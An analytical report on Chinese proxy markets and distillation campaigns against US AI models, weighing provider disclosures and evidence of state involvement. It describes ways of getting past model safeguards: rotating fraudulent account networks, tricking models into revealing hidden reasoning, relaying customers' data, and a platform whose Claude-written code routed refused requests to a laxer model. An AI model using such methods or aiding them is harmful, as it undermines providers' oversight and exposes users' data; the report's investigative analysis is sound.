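The station also handles every request and reply in full, so it can save the text and sell it as training data. Several Chinese developers have said that these logs are the real source of profit and that cheap access is only a way to attract customers. In May 2026, Qian called this claim unverified. In September, Anthropic said that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that the transcripts came from intermediaries that had recorded their users. If that is correct, there is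 a market for such logs, but it is unclear how many stations sell them.

### Who buys access

According to Qian, the customers include professors, students, independent developers, hobbyists, businesses and smaller resellers. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of academic use. Among papers with public code from two major 2024 AI conferences, they found 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 of which used at least one resale service. A wider search found the 17 services in 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China where providers restrict access. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* also names startups and other professional users, who want more stable access than an account bought online can offer.

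Resellers operate fairly openly. In an ordinary Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* finds that Chinese-language offers appear to outnumber those from English-speaking cybercriminals and to be on a much larger scale.

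Qian uses this evidence to argue that Chinese labs are a handful of customers in a much larger proxy market, which would exist without them. She is challenging the White House memo of April 2026 and Anthropic's first disclosure that February, which both present proxies as tools that the labs use to copy American models. Her evidence supports the claim about the range of customers, but it doesn't measure how much each one buys. One lab can send more requests than thousands of individual developers, so labs could be a tiny share of the customers and still account for much of the traffic.

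Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet threats, scanned for relay servers that let users in China reach U.S. AI models despite region bans. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days and later found more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026). The servers were spread over 457 networks. Team Cymru could not see the requests passing through them, so it could not confirm that anyone was using them for distillation.

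Payments are just as hard to interpret. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspected of links to China rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. Labs rushing to copy a new model could cause such a rise, but so could ordinary developers trying it. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says it cannot confirm the cause from its data.

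### Account networks and the limits of a ban

A proxy service with so many customers needs an account network, a set of accounts that it controls and spreads traffic across. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one proxy was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The proxy mixed requests meant to extract Claude's capabilities with those of unrelated customers, so an investigator who looked at a single account might find mostly ordinary work. Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. The networks also split their traffic between Anthropic's own API and cloud companies that sell access to Claude.

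A large network can keep the traffic from each account very low. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If the accounts shared the work equally, each sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many people send by hand. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, was more conspicuous. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 850 per account.

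The Alibaba case also shows that even a large ban can achieve little. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies appear to have used the same suppliers. Knowing that an account belongs to a network therefore isn't enough to tell which company sent a particular request.

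Some labs may run their own proxies. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, set one up through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax built it to collect training data. The choice of models is weak evidence by itself, since customers in China rarely need a proxy to reach Chinese models. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it traced the shell company to MiniMax.

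Banned accounts are easy to replace because different people supply each part of the business. Qian describes traders who sell accounts in bulk, others who sell phone numbers for registration or ways to pay from China, and some who recruit people abroad to pass identity checks. Most handle only one or two of these tasks, so when a provider shuts down one proxy, the proxy's suppliers and customers remain. Qian says the suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

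The operators are also hard to hold responsible. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by anonymous individuals. Four of the 17 have since closed, so customers are used to services disappearing.

If a provider closes an account because an attacker used its stolen key, it cuts off the company that owns the account. Cancelling only the stolen key does less harm to the company, but in both cases an attacker with other keys can switch to another.

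Anthropic says it now tries to link suspicious accounts in proxy networks to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against the whole group rather than one account at a time. This makes it harder for a network to recover from a ban, but the investigation takes time, and any account that Anthropic leaves open in the meantime can keep sending requests.

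## What have the largest known campaigns done?

The largest campaigns that providers have disclosed were all attempts at unauthorised distillation. NSA, CISA and the FBI attribute the earliest one to DeepSeek and trace it back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The traffic figures date from 2026 and come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which counted the traffic in their own logs. Each company decided which requests belonged to a campaign, and outsiders can't repeat the count.

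### Three disclosures in February 2026

In a memo on 12 February, OpenAI told the US House committee on competition with China that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, such as third-party routers that hid the source of requests, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically. Distillation had continued despite OpenAI's efforts to block it, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

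These claims concern methods, not volume, and give little indication of what DeepSeek gained. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Automated collection is consistent with his statement but doesn't show how much the outputs contributed to any finished model.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the operators tried to make it output the full version. Google inferred from the wide range of tasks in the prompts that the operators wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it does not give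 the success rate, number of accounts or duration.

Google named no company or country, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that the case comes from a quarterly self-assessment in which Google appears as both victim and hero.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with what Toner calls the most detailed of the three companies' reports. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, reportedly the only company singled out in OpenAI's memo, therefore accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

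All three labs wanted Claude's skills in coding and agentic work. Moonshot also collected material on operating a computer and interpreting images. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

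Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other companies. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also matched its public product plans. These details give the attributions some support, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records.

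In the same post, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It argued that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. The exchange counts can't establish the first claim because they measure how much the labs collected, not how much their models improved.

### Alibaba and the September counts

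Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. In a letter dated 10 June to the two senators who lead the US Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. These figures appear in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators mainly targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

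Anthropic warned the senators that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, a model the company has not released to the general public. In September it reported seeing no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. The letter's concern was therefore how far a lab could get by copying weaker models.

The September report covers seven labs and gives counts for five of them. Because the periods differ so much in length, the table also shows a daily average.

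| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 864,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

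The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that Anthropic counted all 92 days. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Its two weeks may have been unusually busy, so extrapolating from them to three months would be a guess. DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold from February, but that comparison is also uncertain because Anthropic didn't say how long the earlier campaign lasted and may since have become better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic.

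The two Alibaba counts both include 1 May to 5 June, so adding them to get 180 million would count many exchanges twice. If Anthropic identified Alibaba's traffic in the same way both times, the total from 22 April to the end of July is between 151 million and 180 million.

On the same assumption, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June. That is more than 2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day during the period covered by the letter. The campaign may have more than tripled its daily volume after Anthropic found it, or Anthropic may later have recognised more of the spring traffic as Alibaba's. Anthropic doesn't say which happened. It also doesn't explain how the 25,000 accounts in the letter relate to the smaller numbers in the September report, which lists nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first main pool.

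Anthropic describes how Alibaba turned the traffic into training data. A program added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Alibaba saved the results and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to reproduce given answers. According to Anthropic, these examples helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to develop its training infrastructure and research new model designs.

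Exchanges don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. In an agentic task, a program returns the result of each step to the model in a new request, so a single task can produce dozens of exchanges. Labs also used exchanges to process what they had already collected. Zhipu generated over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, and Anthropic says most of them were for cleaning up extracted text. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the labs had more than enough material for such gains, but the report doesn't give the number of exchanges required.

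Anthropic gives no exchange counts for the other two labs, MiniMax and SenseTime. A count for SenseTime could be misleading because it bought some of its data as recorded conversations. It didn't have to send those requests itself, so they don't appear in its own traffic.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed a much smaller campaign on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

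The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and tried to make the model write it out in plain text. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same approach against Claude, with the references that its API returns in place of the reasoning. The two providers had built different protections, but both still allowed material from one session to work in another.

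Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI counted attempts, which were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity belonged to one operation. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but didn't say how many of the users were in that cluster. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for this attribution, and the company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. This makes the attribution harder to assess than Anthropic's, which names the kinds of evidence behind it.

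In November, OpenAI attributed some of the year's extraction attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Asianet Newsable reports that the pace of these attempts increased significantly over the summer. Anthropic's largest counts come from the same months, which makes a real increase more plausible, although both companies were also looking harder for such attempts by then.

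### How the campaigns ran

The campaigns needed software to divide the work among accounts. In February, Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that followed identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. It compared this to load balancing, which spreads work over several servers so that none becomes overloaded. Spreading requests over accounts lets an operator send more at once, and losing one account does little damage. But the coordination also made the accounts easier to link to one another. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used different types of account and several access routes.

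Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and was able to observe how the campaign responded to a new Claude model. Within 24 hours of the new model's release, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it. Each request names the model it is for, so one person could change that setting for thousands of accounts without a program that makes its own decisions. The quick switch suggests that MiniMax had a stock of questions ready to put to any model.

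Alibaba disguised its first pool of accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned those accounts, a second pool took over. The US agencies describe automatic switching between access routes after a block. According to eSecurity Planet, the routes included the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, transfer stations and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single connection. With such a system, a block stops some requests, but nobody has to restart the collection by hand.

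The agencies also found that the companies checked whether a provider had altered a model's behaviour to frustrate extraction. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google has defences that can make a student model perform worse, and a lab that unknowingly trained on degraded answers could waste an expensive training run. With these checks and a tested set of extraction techniques, like those one lab selected from its 12,000-request trial, an operator can collect replies on a large scale without people reading most of them.

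The labs also used Claude for much of the remaining work, so the disputed traffic included a good deal of skilled labour as well as copying. Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it, and had Claude write tasks, solve them, and score and filter training data. When Zhipu collected hacking skills from another American lab's model, it used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of simulated conversations between a developer and a model. SenseTime used Claude to write the distillation software and to start and monitor training runs.

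### Customers' requests relayed to Claude

Three of the labs also used their own customers as a source of questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and displayed the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges, which gave it real questions with worked answers, and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

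The relay carried about 30,000 requests a day during the ten days Anthropic describes, roughly an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic from May to July. If those days were typical, most of the campaign's traffic was not live relaying.

DeepSeek was more selective. It searched incoming requests for signs that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged those users, and relayed requests from some of them to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic doesn't explain why DeepSeek targeted these users, but coding sessions contain many examples of the skills that the labs were trying to copy.

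As far as Anthropic could tell, Xiaomi's customers received answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models. Xiaomi saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model for free, and then extended the offer, to attract developers whose sessions it could use. The main evidence is that most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but many companies offer free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi would have had the most sessions to replay at the end of the trial whatever its motive.

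The relaying put average users at risk, although Google Threat Intelligence Group had written in February that extraction attacks do not typically do so. According to Anthropic, the requests contained names, email addresses, company data and other sensitive information belonging to hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many requests came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, but Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi had exposed the data of people in the US.

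Some of the exposed material came from people working for state-owned companies or on government systems. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details for several major Chinese firms. DeepSeek relayed requests containing working credentials for a Russian government database, sent by someone handling the data of an agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. It also relayed requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Some of these customers may have chosen a Chinese service partly to keep such data away from American companies, but the data reached Anthropic, which examined and described it. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about this.

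Relayed requests are also harder for a provider to recognise, because they come from different people with different problems and don't have to share a template. In February, Anthropic gave an example of typical distillation traffic, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. The instruction looked innocent and became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

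### How ordinary a single account can look

The last column divides each campaign's reported exchanges by its number of accounts and days, which gives a rough idea of how active one account was per day. The companies did not report this figure.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 | about 857 |
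| Zhipu's cleaning of extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 282 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| July campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |

An account with 6, 13 or 26 exchanges a day looks like a person using a chatbot. No one would type 857 requests a day by hand, but a programmer's coding agent or a small company's product can easily generate that many. A provider that investigated every account with more than 100 exchanges a day would have caught the average account in the first two rows but missed it in the other four, and would also have investigated many paying customers.

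These averages assume that every account was active every day, which is unlikely when a provider keeps banning accounts and the operator keeps replacing them. If each of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts had worked for only nine of the 45 days, it would have averaged 128 exchanges per active day instead of 26. There may also have been a few busy accounts and many nearly idle ones.

Another reason Zhipu's figure could be too low is that it includes only the exchanges that passed through the cleaning step. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, but doesn't say which accounts were used. If they all came from the same 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day. The OpenAI figure could also be too low, since it covers only requests that matched the extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others.

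Even so, the table shows that an operator can't easily run a very large campaign while keeping traffic per account very low. To send 3 million exchanges in a day at the per-account rate of Moonshot's relay, Alibaba would have needed about half a million accounts, twenty times as many as Anthropic reported in June. According to Anthropic's February disclosure, Moonshot's earlier campaign sent over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. That is an average of at least 3,400 per account in total, compared with 56 over ten days in the relay.

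### How the accused companies have replied

The accused companies have said little in the available coverage. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. Euronext reports the same of Alibaba after the June letter. In these reports, the companies neither confirmed nor denied the accusations.

In July, Moonshot issued a denial about the origin of one model, Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" then to judge whether OpenAI's models had been a source, according to Tom's Hardware. The denial came before Anthropic's account of the relaying and OpenAI's accusation in September. Moonshot could also have collected outputs for other models or for later use, which the denial doesn't address. Johnson asked the company about OpenAI's accusation, but his article of 30 September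 contains no answer.

A company could also admit to distillation but deny that it is theft. Toner describes the breach that the three American companies alleged as a contractual one, of their terms of service. Interconnects notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models, although those Chinese models have open weights. This defence would not answer the separate allegations of stolen payment cards, false identities and undisclosed forwarding of customers' data.

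Anthropic's two reports include no responses from the companies they name, so they don't show whether MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi or SenseTime dispute the figures.

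## How strong is the evidence that states are involved?

A provider can often tell which accounts belong together, and sometimes which company or group controls them. Determining whether a government is behind that group is much harder, because the provider's own records seldom show it. News coverage can blur the difference. When the White House sent its memo on distillation to federal agencies in April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an accusation against "China-backed actors", which implies state support, and a few lines later against "mostly China-based actors", which only gives a location.

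### How investigators trace a campaign

Investigators usually start by grouping accounts by network address, payment method and metadata, meaning details sent with a request, such as the type of software that sent it. All three can mislead. A network address identifies only the last machine that passed the request on, and several users in Anthropic's September 2026 report hid behind servers in the United States. A payment card may belong to someone else. Transfer stations mix the requests of many customers, so investigators can end up grouping rival companies together.

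To link a group of accounts to an organisation, investigators need something that identifies the people using them. This can be a match with an employee's public profile, as with Moonshot in February, or something that users typed. Anthropic learned from information shared with Claude that one scientist's work belonged to a state-supported research programme. Another user, in China, claimed to be a defence intelligence writer who led a team of three, and had Claude draft briefings for senior Communist Party, military or state security leaders. Such remarks are fairly good evidence, since someone who wants useful help with their job has a reason to describe it accurately. But people exaggerate, and some invent a role because they expect it to make the model more helpful.

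Anthropic also judged that the intelligence writer used "state-grade tradecraft", because the research was so broad and sophisticated. This seems to conflict with another passage in the same report, where Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI now gives individuals abilities that used to require a skilled team. That passage is about hacking, but the intelligence writer also had Claude's help. The writer's own account of the job and its readers is therefore better evidence of state involvement than the quality of the work.

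Other companies and governments may see parts of a campaign that the provider can't. Their reports are independent confirmation only if they have their own evidence, and Anthropic says it shares its findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Anthropic and three US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) all name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's evidence for these names. But they also name StepFun, a Chinese developer that is not among the seven labs in Anthropic's report, so they probably had at least one other source.

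Readers mostly have to trust the provider's attribution, because outsiders can't see the logs, account lists or payment records. Outsiders also don't know how many suspicious groups of accounts the investigators failed to attribute, or how often a "high confidence" attribution turns out to be wrong. Providers have good reasons for this secrecy, since the logs contain customers' data and attackers would learn what to avoid from a full explanation.

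This is a bigger problem for distillation than for hacking, because most traces of distillation are in the logs of the provider making the accusation. A hacking campaign leaves traces on the victims' computers, where other people can examine them.

### Suspected state operators

The strongest claims of state involvement concern hackers who used a model to attack other targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. It manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing 80% to 90% of the work.

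Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence", but its September 2026 report calls it a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. Anthropic doesn't say that it changed its assessment, and it also uses "suspected" for state groups in general. Still, the difference matters to anyone who cites the earlier report as settled fact. The list of targets doesn't establish state involvement either, because criminals and industrial spies also target technology, finance and chemical companies.

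The case of GTG-20006 is easier to assess. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian, which is weak evidence by itself. The choice of victims is stronger evidence. They included government ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out how a drone's vision system was built. It also took over victims' WhatsApp accounts, where its targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

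The group's sustained interest in Ukrainian officials and military drones fits an intelligence service much better than a business. However, a criminal could have sold some of the material it stole, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. The group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to send malware to guests, a method Microsoft had reported in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. Anthropic also named the group's malware, so other security teams can look for it in their own records. This evidence can confirm that the attacks took place and how they worked, but the link to the Russian state still depends on the targets, the language and earlier reporting.

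Neither case is evidence of a state attack on Anthropic. The hackers needed access to Claude and needed it to comply with their requests, but they wanted other people's secrets. GTG-20006 used its automated cycle of testing and revision against antivirus software and, as far as Anthropic's account goes, not against Claude's safeguards.

### Scientists at state-affiliated institutions

Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could help develop either medicines or weapons. It withholds the countries, institutions and details of the research, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

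In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them with ties to civilian and military institutions in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform sent its traffic through US servers to hide where it came from. It also used a service that retained no data, which left investigators with less to examine.

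The platform's developer treated Claude's refusals as a problem with the product. The developer considered the researchers sensitive to blocked requests, so it set up a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The developer then ran automated tests on the new version using requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if a request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude had written much of this code because the developer described it as a way to handle excessive refusals.

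Anthropic's safeguards kept Claude from answering the original requests. But the scientists could still get an answer from another model, and the platform made the switch for them. A strict safeguard on one model does less good when a capable competitor is more lenient.

Some of these scientists were more closely tied to a state than others. One user drafted a grant application for a state-associated laboratory, but reached Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Two others worked on state-supported research programmes, and one of them asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. In the remaining case, Anthropic mentions a credible institution but no link to a state.

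Anthropic concludes that "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls, but its cases support only the narrower claim that people at state-affiliated institutions use services that evade those controls. It presents no order from an institution or a ministry to get around its restrictions. A state grant doesn't make buying a Claude account a state act, because scientists in most countries depend on public money. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people who built the services appear to have been running a business, and the platform's developer called the academic researchers customers.

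### Companies and the word "likely"

The public evidence of state involvement is weaker for the companies accused of distillation. In their advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting data from American models, but say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

How much the claim that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns adds to the evidence depends on when it knew. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese companies in February 2026. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026. Public reporting is therefore enough to show that the Chinese government knew about the allegations by July 2026 at the latest. It would be more significant if the government knew in late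 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns were already under way.

What the government knew also matters. Distillation is a common technique that Chinese officials openly encourage. A regulator could know that companies trained on the outputs of American models without knowing that the companies used false identities or stolen payment cards to get those outputs.

The Chengdu meeting is some evidence that the Chinese government tolerates the practice. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. If that account is accurate, Chinese regulators heard the complaint and did not promise to stop the collection. They also did not accept that it was theft, so their response is not the same as knowingly sheltering a crime.

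NDTV also reports, citing one unnamed person, that Chinese developers recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. If this is true, the regulator knows about the issue, but it is also a reason to doubt that the state directs the campaigns. Companies collecting data on government orders would have less need to ask what the government allowed.

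### Dates that don't fit

Outsiders can check one part of the advisory, and it contains an error. NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Neither can have helped train the original R1, which the agencies say DeepSeek released in early 2025, and both release dates are late for "mid-2025".

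There may be an innocent explanation. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families. In that case, the error could be in the end date rather than the list of models. The agencies may also have combined records from different periods. Without those records, a reader can't tell which part of the sentence to correct.

The error makes the list useless for working out which American models contributed to R1. It also affects the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data DeepSeek got through distillation. The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which appeared before R1. Only outputs that DeepSeek had collected by then could have made V3 cheaper to train, and those did not include any from GPT-5.

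The broader accusation against DeepSeek still stands, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are on the same list and were available well before R1. OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek employees of collecting outputs automatically, and Anthropic has counted millions of exchanges that it attributes to the company. The wrong dates also do not directly affect the claims about the other five companies. But they are a reason for caution about everything in the advisory that outsiders cannot check, including the judgement that the Chinese government probably knew.

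The entry on Moonshot also raises questions. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it requires no fake account or proxy. The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Moonshot says it built Kimi K3 without distillation.

Anthropic's report from the same month offers little support for the agencies' claim about Fable. According to its introduction, only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. The case studies describe an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. The claim therefore goes beyond what Anthropic has described publicly, though Anthropic published only a selection of its cases and may have left out evidence about Moonshot and Fable.

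### The military customer who thought they were using Kimi

One incident sounds like direct evidence of a Chinese military operation against Claude. A user who was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sent Anthropic surveillance data on a single person, collected from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. The user wanted to know whether the person was behaving abnormally.

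But this was one of the requests that Moonshot secretly relayed to Claude, and the user thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot evaded Anthropic's restrictions. The user didn't create a false account with Anthropic or try to get past its safeguards, and would probably have been alarmed to learn where the data had gone. Anthropic describes the footage but doesn't explain how it connected the user to the PLA, so even the affiliation is hard to check.

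The incident is evidence that someone close to the military used a commercial Chinese model for surveillance. Moonshot's relay delivered military footage to an American company, which a government that had planned the relay would have had strong reason to prevent. DeepSeek's relay did the same with material from engineers building a police system. These incidents suggest that at least some state users didn't know what the companies were doing. Other officials may have known, since one part of a government often doesn't know what another has learned.

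Military purchases of Chinese models are also limited evidence of state involvement. In 2025, Reuters found that several PLA procurement documents mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder. The documents show that the army was interested in these companies' products, but not that it controlled either company or asked it to distil American models.

### What Chinese documents show

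Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers who described their own work. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* gives two examples that involve American models. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that monitors social media.

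The PLA paper is stronger evidence of state involvement than anything in the advisory. Members of the military wrote it, and they had no reason to support an American accusation. However, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are old and fairly weak models, and neither example involves a jailbreak or a large account network. The figure of 80 also includes some papers about distillation in general, such as one on shrinking an image-processing model to run on a drone, so it isn't a count of military projects that copied American models.

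Sunny Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers for Jamestown, argues that Chinese military scientists systematically capture the reasoning of Western models. The army seems to worry that others will do the same to its own models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University published a paper that treated distillation as a security threat and proposed ways to hide information that a model's answers would otherwise reveal.

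In November, Reuters published a broader review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. NDTV reports that the government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. For example, in January 2026 eight national agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for use in industry. Shanghai and Shenzhen have also promoted ways to reduce the computing power that AI needs. The stated aim is to put smaller, cheaper models into factories, and a company could do that by distilling a Chinese model.

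This is the best public evidence against the idea that Beijing openly ordered the campaigns. It can't rule out secret instructions, which would not appear in published documents. A policy of encouragement can have much the same effect as an order if companies know that officials want results and won't ask where the training data came from. Nobody has published evidence that officials intended this, but the documents are compatible with it.

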